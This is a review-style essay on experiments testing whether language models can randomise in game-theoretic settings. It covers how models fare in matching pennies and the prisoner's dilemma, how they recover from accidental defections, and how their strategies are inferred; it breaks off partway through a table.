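In a prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to tell whether an agent can't randomise or has no reason to. *Do Language Models Mix?*, by the economist Joshua Foster, uses a one-round game where predictable play costs points. It is a lopsided version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants the choices to match, and the other, Column, wants them to differ. With a base prize of $10 and a multiplier of k = 8, the prizes are:

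| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

If Row always played Top, Column would always play Right, and Row would never win the $80. In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other does equally well with either choice. Column's own prizes are symmetric, so Row has to play Top exactly half the time, whatever k is. For Row to be indifferent, Column has to play Left only one time in eight, or 1/k of the time in general. Raising Row's big prize should therefore change only Column's play.

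Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), with k at 2, 4 and 8. Each game had 12 versions, which combined three pairs of letters as labels, both ways of assigning the letters to the options, and both orders of the options. The open models answered each version 40 times and the commercial ones 10 times, each time in a new conversation.

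The result for k = 2 shows why the versions matter. The game is symmetric at that value, so Row has no reason to prefer either action, and the equilibrium is an even mix. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Six of the 12 versions list Top first and six list it second, so it chose Top exactly half the time, matching the equilibrium without randomizing. The other five models chose the first-listed action almost as consistently, with Qwen3.8 doing so in 1,432 of 1,440 replies and the commercial models in 348 to 355 of 360.

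With a larger prize for Top, the order affected Row's choices much less, but those choices were no more random. At k = 8, each of the six reasoning models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of its replies. People made the same mistake, choosing Top 96 percent of the time in a game with the same payoff ratios. For 65 of the 72 Row prompts at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 gave the same answer in all 40 replies.

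Foster read a sample of the models' written reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model correctly worked out the equilibrium mix, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

In the Column role, Gemma 4's choices varied somewhat. It chose Left in 16 percent of replies at k = 4 and 15 percent at k = 8, and this time the labels and order made little difference. In the sampled reasoning, replies that chose Right cited its larger weight in the equilibrium, while replies that chose Left treated the two actions as equally good for Column and broke the tie by looking at the players' combined earnings. This suggests that the variation came from which of the two arguments Gemma 4 used, so a share of Left close to the equilibrium's 12.5 percent is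 not evidence that it was randomizing as the equilibrium prescribes.

Models that answered without reasoning made more erratic choices, but much of this variation also came from how the options were presented. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Gemma 4 chose the first option listed in 78 percent of its answers without reasoning. An experimenter who always labels cooperation with the same letter and lists it first can't distinguish a bias toward that label or position from a preference for cooperation.

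Foster also varied the base prize between $10, $100 and $1,000, which scales every payoff without changing the equilibrium. A tenfold increase changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Han and colleagues measured much larger swings in the prisoner's dilemma, but the two results don't conflict, because most of those swings occurred at payoffs below 1 and all of Foster's prizes are at least $10.

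Individual amounts could still matter. At k = 8, Gemma 4's immediate answers in the Column role chose Left 21 percent of the time at $10, 40 percent at $100 and 25 percent at $1,000. With reasoning, GPT-6 Luna's rate went from 18 to 33 to 19 percent. The rate wouldn't peak at the middle amount if an agent were responding to the size of the prize, and Foster concludes that the amount works like a label. Grok's isolated dip at λ = 100 looks like the same kind of effect.

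### Asking a model to randomise

An agent can fail at a mixed strategy by choosing the wrong proportions or by failing to carry out the right ones. To test for the second failure alone, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The nine probabilities ranged from 1 to 99 percent.

When the probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models nearly always chose the likelier letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 960 of their replies, and Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 did so in all 3,840 of theirs. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, but following the instruction would have produced about 166 such choices. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error across the nine probabilities from 9 percentage points, when it answered at once, to 18.

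Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight older models. They asked each model to output a "1" with a given probability and a "0" otherwise, and repeated the request 100 times at each probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a "1" in 2 percent of replies when the target was 45 percent, and in nearly 100 percent once the target passed 50 percent. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum, made essentially no difference. The models also favoured certain words when the target was exactly 50 percent; Gemini, for instance, preferred "sun" to "moon". But a difference of one percentage point in the stated probabilities overrode even the strongest preference.

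When all options are equally likely, a model can't default to the likeliest one, and it picks certain favourites too often instead. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked a model for a fair coin flip 200 times and got heads in 85 percent of calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in just over half of calls.

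The failure has little to do with whether the model knows the equilibrium. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked a small Mistral model for the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, and it correctly answered 50–50. It then chose heads in 78 percent of 1,000 plays. Adding an instruction to play the equilibrium raised that to 82 percent.

This makes some repeated-game strategies hard to specify in a prompt. A deployer might want an agent to play generous tit-for-tat and forgive one defection in three. Based on this evidence, an agent told to cooperate after a defection with probability one third will probably never forgive, and one told two thirds will probably always forgive. The experiments didn't test that instruction in a prisoner's dilemma, but nearly every model tested switched from one rigid rule to the other as the requested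 probability rose.

It also means that variation in an agent's moves is poor evidence that the agent intends to randomise. GPT-5 cooperated 27 times out of 50 after exploiting its partner, though the prompt contained no instruction to randomise.

### When the agent sees its own past moves

So far each choice has come from a fresh conversation. In a repeated game, the harness usually shows the agent its earlier choices, and that changes the pattern of its choices. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row under the same stated probabilities, with or without a list of its earlier choices.

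With the list and a stated probability of 50 percent, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time, but their choices were predictable. Gemma 4's share of the named letter fell from 74 to 50 percent and GPT-6 Luna's from 94 to 55. The five models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices, so someone who always predicted the opposite of the last choice would have been right that often.

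The totals were too regular as well. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time, which would be about 12 sequences out of 48. With a stated probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. At unequal probabilities, the commercial models instead chose the likelier letter almost every time, whether or not their earlier choices were shown to them.

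Models make similar corrections within a single reply. When Yang and Zhang asked for two choices at once, each with a 49 percent chance of "1", the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". With ten choices and a 15 percent chance, most models produced exactly one "1" in most runs. Truly random choices would include three or more in 18 percent of runs. The survey *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that when models trained to follow instructions produce a random sequence, the most common result has no repetitions.

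Strategies elicited through independent queries may therefore misstate how random an agent will be in a game. If GPT-5 cooperates 54 percent of the time after a certain outcome when each query is independent, it might cooperate every other time when it can see what it did after that outcome before. Its average would stay about the same, but it would be much easier to predict. But these models were told to follow stated probabilities, which gave them a target to correct towards. A prisoner's dilemma prompt contains no such target, so the same correction may not occur. Settling this requires testing the agent with the history it will have in the game.

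### Giving the agent a source of randomness

Software can easily produce good random numbers, so the obvious fix is to give the agent a random number generator. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The model decided whether to call the tool, how to use the number and which letter to choose.

This worked almost perfectly when the probabilities were stated. The models called the tool in nearly every decision and usually followed the rule of choosing the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. It worked less well in the game, because the models weren't told to mix their choices or which mix to use. In the table, the error is the average distance from the stated probabilities in percentage points. The opponent's gain is how much more than its equilibrium payoff an informed opponent could earn in the game.

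| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Game decisions using the tool, k = 4 and 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
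| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Even a perfect randomiser would show an error of about 2.5 points with as many replies as the commercial models gave, and about 1.3 points with as many as the open models gave, so the errors with the tool are about as small as they can be.

Foster calculated an opponent's gain by splitting the replies to each prompt in half, finding the opponent's best action against one half, and measuring what that action earned against the other. With the tool available, the opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The estimates for Haiku and Luna were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Luna's estimate is nearly the same as Qwen3.8's, but it is less certain because Luna had a quarter as many replies.

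The remaining weaknesses have different causes. Gemma 4 seldom called the tool once the big prize made Top attractive. Nemotron called it nearly every time but aimed for the wrong mix. At k = 8, it chose Left in 31 percent of its Column replies instead of 12.5 percent. Opponents can also easily exploit such habits at scale, because copies of a model share them. Even with the tool, two copies of Gemma 4 playing Row at k = 8 chose the same action 98 percent of the time.

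Other experiments separate the same two steps. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had models play a horse-racing game in which choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, and gave them a random pick each round. Weaker models ignored the pick. Stronger ones tended to follow it when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium, except against weak opponents, whose habits they exploited instead. When Silva let the Mistral model write code, it wrote a correct coin flip for ordinary matching pennies, but then wrote the same coin flip for a modified game in which it should have played heads only one time in five.

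Some newer methods improve a model's sampling without using a tool. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes some that have the model write a random string before it chooses and others that train it on samples from known distributions. The trained models sample more accurately, even from kinds of distributions they weren't trained on.

If the deployer already knows the right probabilities, Foster recommends stating them and supplying the tool. For a generous tit-for-tat agent, the harness could make the draw and pass on the result. Neither the partner nor the deployer can then predict which defections the agent will forgive, but the long-run rate of forgiveness is reliable. The deployer can also log each draw and check that the agent followed it.

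### The best accuracy a forecast can reach

Whatever randomness remains limits how often anyone can predict the next move. Suppose that an agent cooperates with probability p in a given situation, and a forecaster who can't see the draw predicts cooperation with probability q. The forecast is right if both say "cooperate" or both say "defect", which happens with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

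Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates and q the probability that the forecaster predicts cooperation. If p is above one half, the forecaster's chance of being right grows with q, so always predicting cooperation is best and is right with probability p. If p is below one half, always predicting defection is best and is right with probability 1 − p. No forecast can be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. Imitating the agent by randomly predicting cooperation at the same rate is less accurate. If p = 0.7, always predicting cooperation is right 70 percent of the time, while predicting it in a random 70 percent of cases is right only 58 percent of the time.

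The overall ceiling for a game is the average of the ceilings for its situations, weighted by how often each one arises. If GPT-5 faces the situation with p = 0.54 in a tenth of all rounds and behaves consistently in the rest, the ceiling is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 54 = 95.4 percent. Giving equal weight to the five situations that Pal and colleagues tested yields ceilings of 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 91 for GPT-5, 88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86 for Llama 3.3. The ceilings for GPT-5, Gemini and Llama would be higher in games between cooperators, since the situations in which their choices are uncertain mostly follow a defection.

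The experiments in *Do Language Models Mix?* show how the ceiling falls as the temperature rises. For each prompt version, the share of replies that chose the more common action estimates the best possible accuracy. These are the averages for the open models, answering without reasoning:

| Model | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.5% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90.7% | 82.3% | 71.1% |
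| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 81.6% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

At the same temperature of 1, one model is almost fully predictable while predicting another is close to guessing, so a forecaster can infer little from the temperature alone. Much higher temperatures also produce unusable replies, which made up about 15 percent of Qwen3.8's replies in the game at 1.5. A harness that records unreadable replies as defections would then count defections that the model never chose.

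Estimates like these are slightly too optimistic, because chance makes one action look more common even when both are equally likely. In 40 flips of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 56 percent of the time on average, though no method can be expected to predict the flips with more than 50 percent accuracy.

The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knew only that Gemma 4 was playing Row at k = 2 could do no better than 50 percent, but one who also knew the order of the options would have been right all 1,440 times. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an agent is random, because the forecaster may have left out something that determines the move. Repeating the complete, identical prompt distinguishes the two cases.

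### How many queries are enough

Any estimate of the probability p comes from a limited number of queries, so it has a margin of error. When p is near 50 percent, the usual 95 percent margin for n independent queries is 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

| Queries | Margin if the rate is near 50% | Margin if the rate is near 90% | Highest plausible defection rate if the agent never defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points | 7.1% |
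| 120 | ±8.9 points | ±5.4 points | 3.0% |
| 480 | ±4.5 points | ±2.7 points | 0.8% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries. The last column matters most to anyone worried about rare defections. Even 480 cooperative answers in a row can't rule out an agent that defects one time in 150.

These margins apply to repeated queries of one prompt. Foster collected 480 replies for each game from the open models, 40 for each of 12 versions. If a model always chooses the first-listed action, the extra 39 replies to each version add no information, and the pooled margin of 4.5 points reflects randomness that doesn't exist. The margin for a single version is about 15 points with the open models' 40 replies and about 31 points with the commercial models' 10.

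A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between repeating one version more often, which better measures how random the agent is under that exact prompt, and testing more versions, which shows how far the answer depends on labels and order. If the deployed harness will always use one layout, most of the budget should go to repeating that layout. If the layout will vary, a few repeats of many versions will reveal more, because a model like Gemma 4 at k = 2 shows its habit as soon as someone swaps the two options.

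## Calculating how one unplanned defection affects later rounds

The effect of a rare, unplanned defection depends on what both players do next. A slip is a move that departs from an agent's usual rule, whether because of token sampling, a rounding difference or a reply that the harness misread. If both players use memory-one strategies, a forecaster can calculate how a slip affects later rounds.

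### A chain of four states

Every round ends in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. If, in the current state, the first player's rule gives a probability p of cooperating and the second player's gives q, the next round is CC with probability pq, CD with probability p(1 − q), DC with probability (1 − p)q and DD with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Each player reads the state from its own side, so a round that is CD for the first player is DC for the second. This is a Markov chain, because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Pal and colleagues used this chain, without slips, to score their tournaments.

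Take two copies of the rule they inferred for GPT-5, which always cooperates after CC and DD, never after being exploited, and 54 percent of the time after exploiting its partner:

| This round | Next round CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 54% | 46% |
| DC | 0 | 54% | 0 | 46% |
| DD | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second player defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, the state becomes CD. Let t be the average number of rounds from CD back to CC. After one round, the state is either one-sided again (probability 0.54), with an average of t rounds left, or DD (probability 0.46), with one round left. So t = 1 + 0.54t + 0.46, which gives t = 1.46/0.46, or about 3.2 rounds.

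Further slips may happen in later rounds. If each player's move flips with probability ε, a player whose rule says to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Putting these values into the table and running the chain for many rounds gives the share of time the pair spends in each state.

### What the textbook rules do

Here are the rounds after a slip by the second player, assuming both players use the same rule and nobody slips again. Under Forgiver, the rule that Pal and colleagues inferred for Claude Sonnet 4, a player defects only after being exploited.

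| Rule | Slip | 1 round later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| TFT | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| WSLS | CD | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| Forgiver | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD |

Two GRIM players cooperate only until one of them defects by accident. If each does so in 1 percent of rounds, the chance that neither does in a given round is 0.99² = 0.9801. The chance that cooperation lasts 10 rounds is therefore 0.9801¹⁰, or 82 percent, and the chance that it lasts 100 rounds is 13 percent.

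After one slip, two TFT players take turns retaliating until a second slip. If the player about to retaliate slips, both cooperate again. If the other player slips, both defect until a third slip. In the long run, each of the four combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so each player cooperates half the time, no better than if they chose by tossing coins. Rarer slips make each phase longer but don't change these proportions.

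Two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players return to cooperation two rounds after one defects by mistake. In the first round after the mistake, the exploited player switches to defection because its payoff was bad, and the other keeps defecting because its payoff was good. Mutual defection then gives both a bad payoff, so both switch back to cooperation. In evolutionary simulations reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993), this rule unexpectedly did better than tit-for-tat (TFT).

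Two Forgiver players behave exactly like two TFT players until the second slip. That slip produces either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and Forgiver cooperates after both, so the pair returns to cooperation. In the long run, the pair spends about half its time in mutual cooperation and half taking turns exploiting each other, so about 75 percent of moves are cooperative. If each player slips 1 percent of the time, each phase lasts about 50 rounds on average.

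Forgiver has trouble recovering from a mistaken defection when players move simultaneously. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a version in which players take turns and Forgiver recovers quickly. The exploited player retaliates once, the player who slipped cooperates after seeing that both have defected, and the other player then cooperates too. Agents that answer each other's offers one at a time could therefore recover quickly from a mistake that would lead to a long series of defections if they bid simultaneously.

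### What the inferred rules do

The same calculation works for the other rules that Pal and colleagues elicited. Each row pairs two copies of one rule.

| Rule inferred for | Average rounds from a slip back to CC | Long-run cooperation with 1% slips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (GRIM) | never, unless both slip at once | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Forgiver) | only after another slip | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 87% |
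| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 96% |

Two copies of Gemini's rule can fall into mutual defection even without a slip. The rule opens with cooperation 82 percent of the time, so both copies cooperate in the first round in only 67 percent of games. If just one defects, mutual defection almost always follows. Each copy then cooperates with probability 0.42, so both cooperate in the same round only 18 percent of the time. If only one cooperates, the pair usually returns to mutual defection. Getting from mutual defection to mutual cooperation takes about 8.5 rounds on average. When only one copy defects in the first round, 37 percent of pairs would not have reached mutual cooperation by round ten.

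The 1 percent slip rate may be optimistic. Han and colleagues counted how often each model's moves departed from the textbook rule they most resembled, and found rates of 7.3 to 21.2 percent per round. Two GRIM players who slipped that often would both cooperate through all ten rounds 22 percent of the time at the lowest rate and less than 1 percent of the time at the highest. But these rates probably overstate true slips, because a model that consistently follows a rule that isn't in the textbook set is also counted as departing from the nearest one that is. Han and colleagues call a symmetric flip rate a coarse abstraction.

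### Whether the frequencies stay fixed

These calculations assume that an agent responds to each state in round 40 as it would in an isolated query. Pal and colleagues' prompts with two rounds of history cast doubt on this assumption. The extra round would make no difference if the models used memory-one rules, but it changes the result for every model except GPT-4o. Based on the two-round answers, two copies of Llama return to mutual cooperation about 1.2 rounds after a slip, and two copies of GPT-5 take about 5.7. Two copies of Gemini stay in mutual defection. Two copies of Claude fall into a four-round cycle in which each cooperates once, so cooperation drops to 25 percent until another slip. The one-round answers correctly identify Llama and GPT-5 as the models that recover, but the recovery times calculated from them are off by a factor of two or three.

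More recent models also respond to rounds before the last one. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model that the last round had ended in a given state, let each decide whether to apologise, showed both copies the messages and then asked for their next moves. After a one-sided defection with no earlier history in the prompt, both copies of Mistral Large 3 apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. When the prompt also described the round before, both copies cooperated in 103 of 480 trials, and in nearly all of those 103 the earlier round had been mutual cooperation.

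Two of the other models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, returned to cooperation much more readily. Copies of each almost always cooperated after mutual defection. After a one-sided defection, the defector nearly always apologised and then cooperated 96 percent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 99 percent for Gemini. The exploited copy cooperated less often, at 66 and 46 percent. If those rates held in every round, a pair would be cooperating again after about 1.6 rounds for GPT-5.5 and 2.2 for Gemini. That assumption is doubtful because each trial was a separate scenario rather than a continuing game, and the apologies may have encouraged cooperation. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated after its own defection in 73 percent of trials when it apologised and 41 percent when it didn't, but the model chose whether to apologise, so the difference doesn't show that apologising caused the cooperation.

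Continuing games with real noise are the better test. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports 30-round games between copies of Gemma 3 12B in which software flipped each move with 10 percent probability. In one game without communication, which the paper describes in detail, the agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to probe the other's strategy. They then retaliated out of step, much as two TFT players would. By round 20 each had concluded that the other "is unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and they defected until the end. That conclusion draws on many rounds, whereas a memory-one rule uses only the previous round. This is only one game, though, and a fixed rule that seldom leaves mutual defection could have produced the same moves.

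Across all games without messages, agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09, compared with 0.22 when they could message each other. If the two agents decide independently, the chance that both return in the same round is under 1 percent without messages and about 5 percent with them. Frequencies elicited from prompts without messaging may therefore underestimate how often agents that can communicate return to cooperation.

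In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent chose an amount instead of one of two moves, and larger amounts hurt the partner. The experimenters made the partner take far too much in round 6, and the agent retaliated. In round 7 they made the partner take less than its cooperative share, and the agent immediately returned to the amount that is best for the pair. This demonstration shows an agent responding to a concession after a breach, but a single case can't establish how often agents forgive.

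In theory, agents that try to infer each other's intentions could worsen the effects of an accidental defection. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which one agent mistakes an accident for a deliberate defection, its partner adapts to the reaction, and the errors compound. Above a certain level of noise, both agents fail when they try to infer each other's intentions.

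Noise can help aggressive strategies even when the rules can't change during play. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and then turn them into code. The strategies played 1,000-round matches, with and without noise that flipped 10 percent of moves. In simulated populations of 12 that started with equal numbers of each type, the more successful types spread until one took over. For strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the standard prompt, the aggressive type won 2 percent of simulations without noise and 24 percent with it. Noise raised the aggressive type's share of wins for all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

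### Generosity and contrition

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compare three ways to handle unintended moves. The first is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). The second is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the partner defects. The third is contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player that defected without provocation keeps cooperating when its partner retaliates. They found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrition was even more effective at restoring cooperation among players that had.

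In this chain, two generous TFT players who forgive each defection with probability g take an average of 1/g rounds to recover from a slip. With g = 1/3, the average is three rounds. If players slip 1 percent of the time, their long-run cooperation rate is 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for TFT.

A player that forgives too readily can be exploited. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gains 2 points. If it then returns to cooperation, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which would lose it 3 points. In a long game, an occasional defection therefore benefits the partner when 2 > 3(1 − g), or when g is above one third. Against a partner that always defects, a player with g = 1/3 averages 0.67 points a round instead of the 1 it would get by never forgiving. WSLS does worse, averaging 0.5, because it cooperates in every second round against such a partner.

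A deployer can also try to make an agent more forgiving by telling it that its partner may make mistakes. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a partner that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 normally never cooperated again, but when told that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. When told that the partner would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points because this partner never retaliated.

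### How people handle slips

People adapt to noise even when no one gives them a strategy. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. A computer flipped each move with a known probability of 0, 1/16 or 1/8. Players learned when the computer had flipped their own move, but not when it had flipped their partner's.

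Under the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78 percent of the time without flips, 82 percent when one move in sixteen was flipped, and 59 percent at the higher flip rate. The lower rate thus did not visibly reduce cooperation, although at that rate two GRIM players would cooperate throughout an eight-round game only 36 percent of the time.

The players managed this mainly by being slow to retaliate. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without noise. Once cooperation had broken down, they were only somewhat more willing to restore it than players in games without noise (18 to 33 percent, compared with 6 to 28 percent). Few used TFT or WSLS. The most common cooperative strategies included tit-for-two-tats, which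 retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of GRIM that wait for two or three defections. According to FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

Tit-for-two-tats forgives an isolated slip without needing a random draw, which suits language models because they are bad at randomising. If both players use it, they return to mutual cooperation one round after a slip. However, a partner can defect every second round without triggering retaliation, averaging 4 points a round while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

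Noise also weakened forecasts based on risk dominance. Fudenberg and colleagues varied how much a player's cooperation was worth to its partner. Risk dominance predicted that cooperation would jump between the second and third of their four payoff levels. The biggest jump, from 32 to about 49 percent, came between the first and second, where cooperation first became possible in equilibrium. The risk-dominance threshold therefore deserves less trust when slips are expected than its record in noiseless games suggests.

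### When chance averages out

How much slips affect a whole game depends on how long recovery takes compared with the time between slips and the number of rounds left. If each player slips in 1 percent of rounds, a pair has a slip about every 50 rounds. Two WSLS players recover in two rounds. The player who slips earns 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, so it loses nothing. Its partner earns 0 and then 1, so it loses 5 points. In a 100-round game worth about 300 points to each player, a couple of slips hardly change the total, so a forecast of the average is also a good forecast for any single pair.

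For two GRIM players, the total depends almost entirely on when the first slip happens. If neither player slips, each earns 300 points in 100 rounds. If the first slip happens in round 10, they earn 117 and 122. On average, such pairs cooperate for 43 of the 100 rounds, but half have broken down by round 35 and 13 percent never do. Someone who knows both rules and the exact slip rate could forecast the overall total for a thousand such pairs quite well, but not the total for a single pair.

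TFT and Forgiver pairs are in between, settling at 50 and 75 percent cooperation respectively over thousands of rounds. Because each phase lasts about 50 rounds, a 100-round game may consist mostly of cooperation or mostly of retaliation. For Gemini's rule, the opening round can matter more than later slips if the game is short.

When games played under the same conditions vary widely, as Chojnacki found with Mixtral, chance defections may be affecting later rounds. If a model moves freely between cooperation and defection, long games should have similar averages. A tester who sees such a spread should report the distribution of games, because the average describes few of them.

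## Fitting and scoring a model of an agent's play

A forecaster must measure the rules agents play by before calculating how long the agents take to recover from a slip. With only a log of past games, the forecaster has to infer those rules from the moves, and different rules often produce the same moves.

### Partners that reveal the rule

The table shows how five rules play six rounds against three partners whose moves are fixed in advance. Forgiver defects only after being exploited.

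| Rule | Partner plays C C C C C C | Partner plays C C D C C C | Partner plays C C D D C C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| TFT | C C C C C C | C C C D C C | C C C D D C |
| GRIM | C C C C C C | C C C D D D | C C C D D D |
| WSLS | C C C C C C | C C C D D D | C C C D C C |
| Forgiver | C C C C C C | C C C D C C | C C C D C C |

A partner that always cooperates can't separate ALLC, TFT, Forgiver, GRIM and WSLS, however many games it plays. A partner that defects once identifies ALLC, but TFT still looks like Forgiver and GRIM still looks like WSLS. A partner that defects twice in a row separates both of those pairs, but WSLS now looks like Forgiver. A tester who uses both defecting partners can tell all five rules apart if the agent makes no mistakes. Real agents do make mistakes, so the tester has to repeat the games with each partner.

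Some situations never come up in an agent's games, whatever its partner does. For example, an agent that always cooperates never exploits a partner, so its games don't show what it would do after exploiting one. To find out, a tester has to describe that situation in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did.

### Matching games to textbook rules

Strategy classifiers label a player's moves in each game with the textbook rule they most resemble. Han and colleagues checked whether ALLC, ALLD, TFT or WSLS would have made exactly the same ten moves as the player against that partner. If only one rule fitted, it became the label. If several fitted, a small neural network selected one of them, and if none fitted, it selected from all four.

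The network was trained only on simulated games, in which players followed one of the four rules against random opponents and slipped in 0 or 5 percent of their moves. On new games of the same kind, it identified the right rule 98.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 93.6 percent when players slipped in 10 percent of moves, and to 81.1 percent when they slipped in 20 percent.

Those figures apply to players who follow one of the four rules, which the language models mostly didn't. The table shows how well the labels fitted 24,000 sets of ten moves, including those of a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

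| Label | Only one rule fits exactly | Several rules fit exactly | No rule fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| ALLD | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
| TFT | 5.4% | 0% | 94.6% |
| WSLS | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |

Overall, about 60 percent of the records fitted no rule, so nearly all the TFT and WSLS labels are the network's best guesses about play that breaks both rules at least once. Han and colleagues therefore take a label to mean that the play resembles that strategy, and they don't claim to have identified any model's strategy.

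When several rules fitted a player's moves, the network almost always chose the ALLC label. A tit-for-tat player that met a steady cooperator would probably get that label too, and a forecaster who took it literally would wrongly expect the player to tolerate defection.

The classifier also can't identify a rule outside its set, such as GRIM or Forgiver. In the table of scripted partners, a GRIM player facing a single defection makes the same moves as WSLS, so the classifier would label it WSLS, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

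Requiring high confidence doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. In their earlier study, Huynh and colleagues compared several classifiers and found that a network of the same type handled slips best, with about 94 percent accuracy when 5 percent of moves were slips. They then kept only games in which the classifier gave one rule a probability above 90 percent. But a classifier has to divide all its probability among the rules it knows, so high confidence means only that one of them fits much better than the others. WSLS was the most common label for GPT-4o, at 34.1 percent, whereas Pal and colleagues elicited GRIM from the same model. The missing GRIM label may explain part of the difference, though the prompts also differed.

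### The agent's own last move and its partner's

A forecaster can avoid labels altogether by estimating the four probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. Two averages summarise them:

weight of the partner's last move = ½[(p_CC − p_CD) + (p_DC − p_DD)]

weight of the agent's own last move = ½[(p_CC − p_DC) + (p_CD − p_DD)]

The first is how much more often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, with the agent's own move held fixed. The second does the same for the agent's own move, with the partner's held fixed. Here are the values for three textbook rules and the five models in the main study by Han and colleagues:

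| Player | Weight of partner's last move | Weight of own last move |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 0 |
| GRIM | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| WSLS | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
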